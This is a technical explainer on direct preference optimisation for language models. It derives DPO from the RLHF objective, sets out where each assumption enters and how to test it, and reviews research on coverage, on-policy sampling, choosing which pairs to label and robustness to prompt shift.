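# The assumptions behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), and how to check them

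## How DPO is derived and where each assumption enters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard technique. Once the judgements are collected, RLHF first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then uses reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO replaces these two stages with one, training the language model on the judged pairs with a classification loss, without fitting a reward model or sampling text during training.

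DPO's convenience mattered because, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, many groups were struggling to get open-source versions of RLHF working when the paper came out in May 2023. He says that Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and other models trained with DPO opened up the field that autumn. Rafailov and colleagues also claimed that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Their proof takes only a handful of lines, but most of them introduce an assumption that a real training run can violate.

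### Policies and comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it has a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens t₁ to t_n, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as a product:

π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) · π(t₂|x, t₁) · … · π(t_n|x, t₁, …, t_(n−1))

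In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here, an action is an entire response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token add up over a long response.

Each training example is a *comparison*: a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a rater preferred. We write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. In the standard set-up, both responses come from a model that has already been trained on good demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most public datasets either use a single rater or release only the majority verdict. The share of people who would choose y⁺ is therefore usually unknown, even though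 DPO's derivation models that share.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, RLHF needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is a 1952 proposal by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response has a score r, and for two responses y₁ and y₂

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the difference between two responses' scores, which equals the log-odds of preferring the first to the second. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these differences, so it doesn't change any prediction.

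The Bradley-Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose raters choose A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, and under Bradley-Terry they multiply, so raters must choose A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no set of scores fits, even though the raters' ranking is consistent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as a "useful approximation" that often works well, which seems fair.

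The reward model learns its scores by maximum likelihood. Training minimises

−E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E denotes the average over the comparisons.

### The objective that RLHF maximises

With a reward r in hand, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here the prompts x come from a dataset and the responses y from π itself. The second term penalises π for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen model that is normally the supervised fine-tuned one from which training starts. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward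 model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The reference policy and β are design choices, not claims about people or data that could turn out false. They define what "optimal" means in the rest of the derivation, so a bad choice gives DPO and RLHF the same bad optimum.

Generating text involves discrete steps, so the RLHF objective is not differentiable and is usually optimised with a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO starts from the fact that this objective has an exact closed-form solution.

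### Solving for the best policy

Write the KL penalty as an average and the objective becomes the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves the average of

log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] )

The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum has the name *partition function*:

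Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), over all possible responses y

Call the normalised distribution q. The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ q ) − log Z(x) for each prompt. The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore q:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

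**The policy class.** That last step works only if q is in the policy class. Rafailov and colleagues carry it out for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. This amounts to assuming a table with a separate entry for every prompt-response pair. A transformer with a fixed number of parameters can represent far fewer policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) addresses this gap. When the network cannot express the true reward, DPO returns a projection of that reward onto the set of rewards the network can express.

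The derivation assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The formula multiplies by π_ref, so a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Language models meet this condition because their output layer gives every token some probability above zero. Responses with tiny reference probabilities are still a practical concern, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the reward DPO infers for them is poorly calibrated.

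### Reading the reward off the policy

Knowing π_opt does not yet help much, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is too expensive to estimate well. So Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the *implicit reward*, which is β times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Any policy defines an implicit reward, even if nobody trained a reward model.

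Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt count as equivalent, because they predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. In Theorem 1, Rafailov and colleagues show that every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for some model π, provided that β is positive and the reference gives every response a probability above zero. They also prove that this member is unique, and conclude that DPO proceeds without loss of generality. However, the theorem allows π to be any distribution, and a particular network may not be able to represent the one required.

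The derivation so far has not used the Bradley-Terry model. The inversion follows from the penalised objective alone, so a different model of choice can be used from this point, as in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024).

### Substituting into Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the term β log Z(x), and it cancels:

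P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The intractable sum cancels, leaving only probabilities that two language models can compute. This cancellation is the central step in DPO, and it is where the Bradley-Terry assumption enters. If raters' choices do not come from scores, the left-hand side is still a real preference rate, but there may be no policy that satisfies the equation for every pair at once. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this failure with a quantity they call triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. Rafailov and colleagues show that the cancellation also works for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

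### The loss and its gradient

The final step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π_opt and fits it by maximum likelihood, just as RLHF fits its reward model. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward of π_θ, and call m = r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) the *margin*. The DPO loss is

−E[ log σ(m) ]

The KL penalty appears in this expression only through β and the reference probabilities inside the margin, and no term measures the KL divergence itself. Raheja and Pochhi conclude from this that DPO enforces the KL constraint at the optimum but not during the training that leads up to it.

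For the estimation step, Rafailov and colleagues assume access to "a static dataset of comparisons" sampled from the true preference distribution. The loss is an average over that dataset, so it provides information only about the responses the dataset contains (coverage), and that information is only as accurate as the labels are about what people prefer.

Since the derivative of log σ(m) is σ(−m), the chain rule gives the gradient:

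−β · E[ σ(−m) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x) ) ]

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, with a weight of σ(−m). At the start the policy equals the reference, so all margins are zero and every comparison has weight 0.5. A comparison with a margin of 2 has weight 0.12, and one with a margin of −2, which the policy still gets wrong, has weight 0.88. The appendix of the original paper swaps the two responses inside the weight, but the main text is correct and Lambert's chain-rule derivation agrees with it. The weight matters, because a baseline without it, which raised log π(y⁺|x) and lowered log π(y⁻|x), produced summaries that degenerated into repeating "when" endlessly.

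The gradient acts on a difference. Both responses can lose probability as long as y⁻ loses more, a pattern known as likelihood displacement.

### What the equivalence does and does not require

Not all of these conditions can be met by collecting more data. The derivation requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class contain every distribution, and more comparisons won't make either true. Coverage and label reliability matter because the data are finite, and spending more on raters and sampling improves them. Whoever trains the model chooses the reference policy and β. Wills and colleagues make a related distinction in their error bounds, which have separate terms for the failure of Bradley-Terry, limited model capacity and finite samples. They prove that a larger network can make the capacity term arbitrarily small but leaves the Bradley-Terry term unchanged.

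DPO and RLHF can agree and both be wrong. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a short proof that the policy minimising the DPO loss is identical to the policy RLHF would derive from the best-fitting reward model. The proof applies to any dataset, whether or not it reflects people's preferences, and relies on every policy being optimal for some reward. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, an idealised DPO and an idealised RLHF reproduce the errors in the same way. The proof also requires that a best-fitting reward exist. With one label per pair it may not, because an unrestricted reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the rewards for y⁺ and y⁻.

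### Does it matter where the pairs came from?

In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the two responses come from the reference model. The derivation does not assume this absence of distribution shift, so DPO does not necessarily fail when the responses come from somewhere else.

For a single pair, the expected logistic loss is lowest when the predicted preference rate equals the true one. A policy that matches the true rate on every pair therefore minimises every term of the loss, and so minimises their weighted sum however often each pair appears. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in their setting, DPO finds the RLHF policy whatever the pair counts if the reward is *realisable*, meaning that its optimal policy lies in the policy class. If the reward is not realisable, no policy in the class matches every pair, so DPO trades off errors on different pairs, and the result depends on the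 pair counts.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, reach the same point from the side of the preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, they observe, the optimum of certain objectives can be "sampling-invariant", and they call the invariance fragile because it disappears for general preferences. Their analysis assumes full support, so that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. (Readers who follow their formulas should know that their β is the inverse of DPO's.)

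The equivalence between DPO and RLHF requires full support, meaning that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the preference data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset. If a policy minimises the loss, moving probability from those responses to ones no rater saw leaves the loss unchanged, as long as the probability ratios among the rated responses stay fixed. Without full support, the RLHF optimum therefore still minimises the DPO loss, but so do many other policies, some of them terrible.

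With unlimited data, full support and a realisable Bradley-Terry reward, the source of the pairs doesn't affect the optimum. In practice at least one of these conditions always fails, and the source can then matter a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues recognised this problem when reusing public datasets, whose responses often come from a model nobody else can obtain. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. They say this "helps mitigate the distribution shift" between the true source and the reference that DPO uses.

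The three experiments in the DPO paper differ in where their preference data came from. For each of 25,000 prompts, the film-review experiment sampled four completions from its own fine-tuned model and formed all six pairs. The Reddit summarisation experiment used comparisons of summaries from a different but similarly trained model. The dialogue experiment used responses from an unknown large model, with a substitute reference model. The film-review experiment matches the theory most closely, and in it DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that the loss optimises the intended objective under favourable conditions. However, a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and always preferred the more positive text, so the data contained no probabilistic preferences, such as 75% or 90%, for the Bradley-Terry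 model to describe.

### A worked example with two responses

In this example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Raters prefer A 75% of the time, the reference model gives each response probability 0.5, and β is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. In the inverted formula, the reward gap equals β times the change in the log probability ratio, so the log ratio must change by 1.10/0.1, or about 11. This multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(10 log 3) = 3^10 = 59,049. If the odds start even, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 59,049/59,050, or 99.998%, and produces B about once in 59,000 samples.

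A quarter of the raters preferred B, yet the trained policy almost never produces it. A perfectly executed RLHF run would end at the same policy, so this is not a malfunction of DPO. B nearly disappears because the KL penalty is small compared with the gain in reward. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty for abandoning B is therefore at most 0.07, while putting all the probability on A raises the expected reward by 0.55. The policy still implies the correct preference rate, since multiplying the change in its log ratio of A to B by β and applying σ gives exactly 75%.

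The result is very sensitive to β. Only at β = 1 does the policy match the raters, choosing A 75% of the time. At 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, it chooses A 90% of the time, and at 5, the largest value they tried, about 55%. At β = 0.1, even a 55% majority produces a policy that picks the favourite 88% of the time. A low β amplifies errors in the estimated preference rate in the same way.

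Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove the general rule for any pair and any reference:

optimal odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

If only one rater labels a pair, the observed preference rate for the chosen response is 100%, which implies infinite odds. The true rate may be 75%, but we can't tell that from a single label.

The rule also implies that if the reference favours B by more than 59,049 to 1, the optimal policy still favours B after training. Small differences per token can produce such a ratio because log-probabilities add up. For two responses of 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.055 per token is enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation relies on a further, unstated assumption, that the RLHF-optimal policy gives more probability to the response people prefer. They argue that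 DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives wherever this assumption fails.

The warning about references is sound, but the second part of the argument goes too far. The equation behind the loss links the preference rate to the *change* in the two responses' log ratio from π_ref, and it holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. If labels occur at their true rates, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at the RLHF policy, even when that policy prefers the worse response, as Yang and colleagues accept it does here. They describe DPO as pushing the margin ever upwards, but this fits datasets with a single label per pair and results from having finite data. The rest of their objection concerns the choice of π_ref and β.

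The table matches each assumption to its place in the derivation and to a practical check.

| Assumption | Where it enters | Practical step that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model is a sound anchor | RLHF objective | Before training, compute the reference's log-probabilities for both responses in each comparison |
| β sets a sensible price for leaving the reference | RLHF objective | Work out the optimal odds for a typical preference rate, then train at several values |
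| The network can express the optimal policy | Solving for the best policy | Fit a larger model, or a separate reward model, to the same comparisons and compare the loss on held-out pairs |
| Preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores | Substitution that cancels Z(x) | Collect repeated labels on sets of three responses and check whether the log-odds around each set sum to zero |
| The comparisons cover what the policy will produce | Averaging the loss over a static dataset | Sample from the policy during training and look for kinds of response that the dataset lacks |
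| Labels reflect true preference rates | Averaging the loss over a static dataset | Ask several raters to relabel a random sample |

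## Choosing where the compared responses come from

The first practical decision in a DPO run is which responses to show the raters. A team can download a public dataset of responses from other people's models, sample pairs from its own reference model, or keep sampling from the policy as training changes it. The choice matters a great deal because real datasets often hold only two to four responses per prompt, far short of the full support that DPO's equivalence with RLHF requires.

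People use "distribution shift" for three problems with the pairs. *Source mismatch* means that a model other than the reference wrote the responses. *Policy drift* happens during training, when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the pairs. It can occur even if the reference model wrote every pair, because training is meant to change what the model writes. *Prompt shift* appears after training, when users ask for things the training prompts did not include. Sampling fresh responses from the policy helps with source mismatch and policy drift, but not with prompt shift.

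*Coverage* describes how well the compared responses represent those that a given policy would produce. The simplest measure, the coverage ratio, divides a response's probability under that policy by its probability of appearing in the data, and takes the largest result over all prompts and responses. A ratio of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, while a ratio of 50 means that the policy produces some response 50 times as often as the data contain it. Higher ratios mean worse coverage, and the ratio is infinite if the policy can produce a response that could never appear in the data.

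### Three responses, one of them never compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, β is 1, and raters compare only the first two responses. They prefer the first 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1.

| | First | Second | Third | Odds of first to second | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 4 to 1 | 0.17 |
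| Policy B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 4 to 1 | 1.78 |

Both policies raise the odds of the first response against the second from 1 to 4, so both have the same DPO loss, the lowest possible, even though policy B gives the third response nine times in ten.

The two policies imply different results for the missing comparisons. According to the implicit rewards in the table, raters would choose the third response over the first 38% of the time under policy A and 98% under policy B. If 98% is right, B is the RLHF optimum. If instead the third response would lose to the second nine times in ten, then with the second response's reward set to zero, A scores 0.60 on the RLHF objective, the untrained reference scores 0.40 and B scores −3.64. The data don't favour either possibility.

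If the third response had a reference probability of 0.10, it would appear in 19% of pairs sampled from the reference, and the ambiguity would soon disappear. But nearly all possible responses to a real prompt are far rarer than that. When a dataset has only one pair for a prompt, every other response to that prompt is in the same position as the third response here.

### Why RLHF needs less coverage

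Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the reference model generated the pairs, so their result concerns policy drift and not source mismatch. They also assume that, on responses drawn from the reference model, DPO's implicit reward differs from the true reward by a small mean squared error ε. If the coverage ratio is at most C for every policy, a condition they call global coverage, the trained policy falls short of the RLHF optimum by at most on the order of C√ε. If global coverage fails, some policies with the same small error score minus infinity on the RLHF objective.

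The minus infinity comes from a third response with a reference probability of exactly zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite if the policy gives that response any probability. A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so real failures are finite, but the bound is still too loose to be useful. A response of 50 tokens that each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so the factor C in the bound is at least 10¹⁵.

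RLHF does not need global coverage because engineers can clip the reward model's scores to a fixed range, and the algorithm estimates the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. Song and colleagues show that if the learned rewards stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference is at most 2R/β. The data therefore need to cover only the policies within that distance, a weaker condition called local coverage. In the three-response example, clipping the scores to between −1 and 1 prevents RLHF from giving the third response a probability above 25%, however wrong the reward model is about it.

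This protection is much weaker at lower values of β. With the same clipping and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, which is too high to have any effect in the example. Song and colleagues also point out that the coverage ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence. RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, but it may still need a lot because its reward model also has to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared.

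### Will training actually find the bad policy?

The theorem shows that bad policies with a low loss exist, but not that gradient descent ends up at one. Suppose the model in the example is a table with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. Each DPO step raises the first response's logit, lowers the second's by the same amount, and leaves the third's unchanged. Training that starts from the reference ends near (0.73, 0.18, 0.08), which is close to policy A.

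A neural network shares its parameters across responses, so training on one pair of responses also changes the probabilities of others. Suppose the network has learned only one feature, length, and that the first response is one unit longer than the second, while the third is two units longer than the second. If training multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 4, it does so by multiplying the odds by 4 for each extra unit of length. The third response therefore gains a factor of 16 over the second, and its probability rises from 10% to 42%, even though no rater has seen it. This extrapolation helps if raters like very long answers, but it makes the model too wordy if they like only moderately long ones.

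Song and colleagues construct a case in which the best response is missing from the data, but DPO still finds it because it shares features with responses that are present. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports the same effect in a real model. After one training step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one rose noticeably, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. The data therefore need to cover the features that the network uses to tell responses apart, not every individual response. This requirement is much easier to meet, though nobody can list those features in advance.

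### Controlling drift without new labels

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which restores the part of RLHF that keeps the policy near the reference. At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy, estimates the KL divergence on them, and adds this estimate, weighted by λ, to the loss. The new samples need no labels, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the value network that PPO trains. Its main additional computation is generating text during training.

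In the three-response example, the added term distinguishes A from B. Among policies with 4-to-1 odds, the KL divergence is lowest when the third response has probability 0.12, so HyPO would end up near A.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts with two small open models from the Pythia family. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary in 50.5% of cases after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO, and the KL divergence from the reference model was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%. PPO still had a higher win rate in comparable earlier work. DPO's divergences of 45 to 69 show how far it can drift from its reference model despite its supposed KL constraint.

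HyPO only restrains the policy. Even if the third response is the best one, HyPO keeps it at about 12% indefinitely, because the method collects no judgements about that response. To learn whether the response is good, someone or something has to compare it with the others.

### Sampling and labelling as training proceeds

On-policy DPO collects those judgements. In its plainest form the procedure is:

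1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Ask a labeller which response is better.
3. Train on the new pairs with the usual DPO loss, keeping the original reference model in the formula.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

People usually call this iterative DPO when the batches are large and the rounds are few. Some versions also replace the reference model after each round.

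Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this should help. They study a simplified language model in which a response's log-probability is its log-probability under the reference plus a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Training changes only the weights. To measure coverage, they divide the variance among the target policy's responses by the variance among the sampled ones, for each direction in which the features can vary. The coverage ratio is the largest of these values. For instance, if all the sampled responses have the same length, comparing them gives no information about length, and the coverage ratio is infinite for a target whose responses vary in length.

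When all n labelled pairs are sampled from the reference model, provably no offline method, including DPO, can bring the expected error in the weights below roughly √(C/n) in the worst case. Here C is the worst coverage ratio of the target by any policy no farther from the target than the reference is allowed to be. The worst case arises when the reference concentrates on a few responses but the target spreads its probability over many, so most pairs repeat the same comparisons. Reaching an error of ε then takes about C/ε² pairs, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the reference and the target.

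If another model wrote the responses, its coverage ratio replaces the reference model's. Using a different model can therefore help, because pairs from a stronger model may cover the target policy better than pairs from the reference model.

An on-policy learner can do better because coverage improves as it learns. The first batch brings the policy somewhat closer to the target. The policy then generates responses more like the target's, so the next batch is more informative and brings it closer again. If r is the current distance from the target and C(r) is the worst coverage ratio at that distance, the distance after another round of n pairs is about √(C(r)/n).

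If C(r) equals e^(2r), the upper bound shown by Kim and colleagues, and the other constants are 1, then the coverage ratio at a starting distance of 3 is about 403. With 403 pairs per round, the distance falls from 3 to 1, then to 0.14, 0.057 and 0.053, using about 1,600 pairs in total. An offline learner with 1,600 pairs from the starting model reaches only 0.5, and would need about 145,000 to match the on-policy result. The true constants are much larger, so this example illustrates the pattern but doesn't indicate how many pairs are needed in practice.

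Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch must contain on the order of C pairs, because a starting policy that almost never writes good responses rarely gives the labeller one to choose. Kim and colleagues call the gap between the two approaches exponential, but this refers only to the factor that multiplies C, which falls from 1/ε² to about log(1/ε). The total still includes a separate 1/ε² term, because individual labels are noisy whichever model wrote the responses.

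In this analysis, the middle rounds can be small under a slightly stronger condition on how coverage worsens with distance. It therefore makes sense to use most of the labels early, when coverage is bad, and in the last round, when precision matters. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution computed in advance to spread responses across the feature space. In theory, it needs only two rounds, and the number of labels it needs no longer depends on C. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, and they leave the sampler out of their main experiments.

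The proofs assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the target policy is realisable with the chosen features, and that the labeller picks each response at exactly the true preference rate. Real language models do not have fixed features. If the target is not realisable, an error remains that further rounds do not remove, and more coverage would not help.

### What the on-policy experiments found

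Kim and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries for five rounds, sampling two summaries per post in each round. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reward model chose between them, and GPT-5 mini judged the results. Across five runs, on-policy DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, which levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data.

The general chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. The model's win rate was 32.0% before DPO. It rose to 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO, and to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds of on-policy DPO. Offline DPO did better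 than on-policy DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (57.2 against 55.5), and on the ARC science questions (65.6 against 64.5).

These comparisons overstate what on-policy sampling itself contributes. The summarisation baseline was trained for five passes over the first round's pairs, while the on-policy run got newly labelled pairs every round and so had five times as many. Some of its advantage may come from the extra data. A fairer baseline would also get new pairs each round, but with responses always sampled from the starting model. The offline run's decline after one pass looks like ordinary overfitting, which new pairs from any source might have prevented.

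### The cost of a judge

Three rounds over 40,000 prompts require 240,000 generated responses and 120,000 judgements. Few teams can pay people to make that many judgements, or wait for them between rounds, so the labeller is nearly always another model. In the summarisation experiment, the judge was almost five times the size of the model being trained.

Training a reward model to label the pairs takes away much of DPO's simplicity. It reintroduces the component that DPO was meant to remove, although it still avoids reinforcement learning. The reward model also has its own coverage problem, because it was trained on an earlier set of responses and each round of on-policy DPO uses it to label responses further from that set.

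More rounds cannot correct for a biased judge, because the policy converges to the judge's preferences rather than people's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that repeated training on signals from one AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. A reasonable precaution is to have people relabel a few hundred pairs from each round. If their agreement with the judge falls from one round to the next, the policy has probably moved to responses that the judge cannot assess, and it is time either to stop training the policy or to retrain the judge.

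### Better preferred responses or a wider gap?

A team limited to one fixed dataset still has to decide which responses to put in it. Many people believe that pairs with a large difference in quality are the most useful for training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They collected five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to rank them from best to worst, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations.

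One experiment on UltraFeedback prompts always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the preferred one. Moving the preferred response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. A second experiment always used the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one across the other four tiers, and the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. In a further test, widening the gap between the two responses by choosing worse rejected ones, with the preferred ones unchanged, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better preferred responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

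Coverage is one possible explanation for these differences. The optimal policy mostly produces good responses, so if the dataset contains none, the network has to extrapolate to them.

Imitation could also explain some of the effect. Pan and colleagues prove that if the preferred responses are fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy and β is small, a DPO step is nearly the same as a step of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with a KL penalty. When they tested this arrangement on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Before paying for comparisons with excellent responses, a team should check how much it would gain from fine-tuning on those responses alone.

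Pan and colleagues also added rejected responses generated by the model itself to an offline dataset. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% gave no further gain. They avoided larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data makes training unstable. Kim and colleagues used only on-policy pairs and saw steady improvement over three rounds, so fully on-policy training is not always unstable. Still, a small on-policy share takes little compute to generate and seems a sensible first experiment.

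All these results depend on a reward model to score quality and an AI judge to assess success, and the two may share biases that people do not have. The models are also small by late-2026 standards.

### Which pairs deserve a label?

Generating a response costs far less than having a person judge it, so a team could generate many candidates from the reference model and pay for labels on only the most informative pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) works out which pairs those are.

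Their criterion combines two matrices. One, I, measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in each direction of the model's parameters. The other, Σ, measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction. Han and colleagues prove that with n labels, DPO's shortfall from the RLHF optimum is proportional to

trace( I · Σ⁻¹ ) / n

up to constants (using a pseudo-inverse where Σ has no inverse), and that no other method can do better than this rate with the same pairs. The trace is large when the policy is sensitive to some direction that the pairs say little about. The best selection makes it as small as possible, so it favours pairs that differ in ways that matter to the policy and that other pairs leave uncertain. Since the matrices depend on the unknown optimal policy, Han and colleagues compute them at the reference model, which they show works well if the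 optimum is close by.

In simulations with a sharply peaked reference and similar rewards, the paper's method performed almost as well as a version that knew the optimum. Choosing pairs in proportion to the reference's probabilities did badly and hardly improved with more labels, because it kept comparing the same likely responses. This raises some concern about the standard recipe, which chooses pairs in effectively the same way by sampling two responses from the reference and labelling them.

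The tests on language models are less decisive. Han and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using only 175 labelled pairs. The selected pairs gave more reward at a given KL divergence than arbitrary pairs did. They then selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. At all three sampling temperatures, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. However, arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and the theory assumes a realisable reward and an optimum near the reference. If the optimum is far from the reference, pairs sampled from the reference may not contain the relevant responses, and no method of selecting among those pairs can supply them.

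### When users ask for something else

None of these methods addresses prompt shift, since they all draw prompts from a fixed collection. One way to address it is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst case among many possible versions of the data instead of for the average. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this to DPO.

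Ordinary DPO gives each of the n comparisons in a batch the weight 1/n. The robust version looks for the weights q₁ to q_n that make the weighted loss as large as possible, subject to a limit ρ on how far they may move from equality:

½ · Σ |q_i − 1/n| ≤ ρ

The method then takes a training step with those weights, which are simple to find in this case. In a batch of ten, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.1. If ρ is 0.2, the weights of the two comparisons with the lowest loss drop to zero, and the weight of the one with the highest loss rises to 0.3. Training therefore puts the most weight on what the model currently gets most wrong, because similar cases may be more common in future prompts.

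Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google, on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on two other preference datasets. On comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the score rose from 61.1 with standard DPO to 64.4 with ρ = 0.4. On HHH Alignment, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the score rose from 69.2 with standard DPO to a best of 70.6 with ρ = 0.8, but fell to 68.5 with ρ = 0.4 and 64.5 with ρ = 1. The best ρ depends on the shift, and finding it requires data from the new prompts, which a team preparing for unknown prompts does not have.

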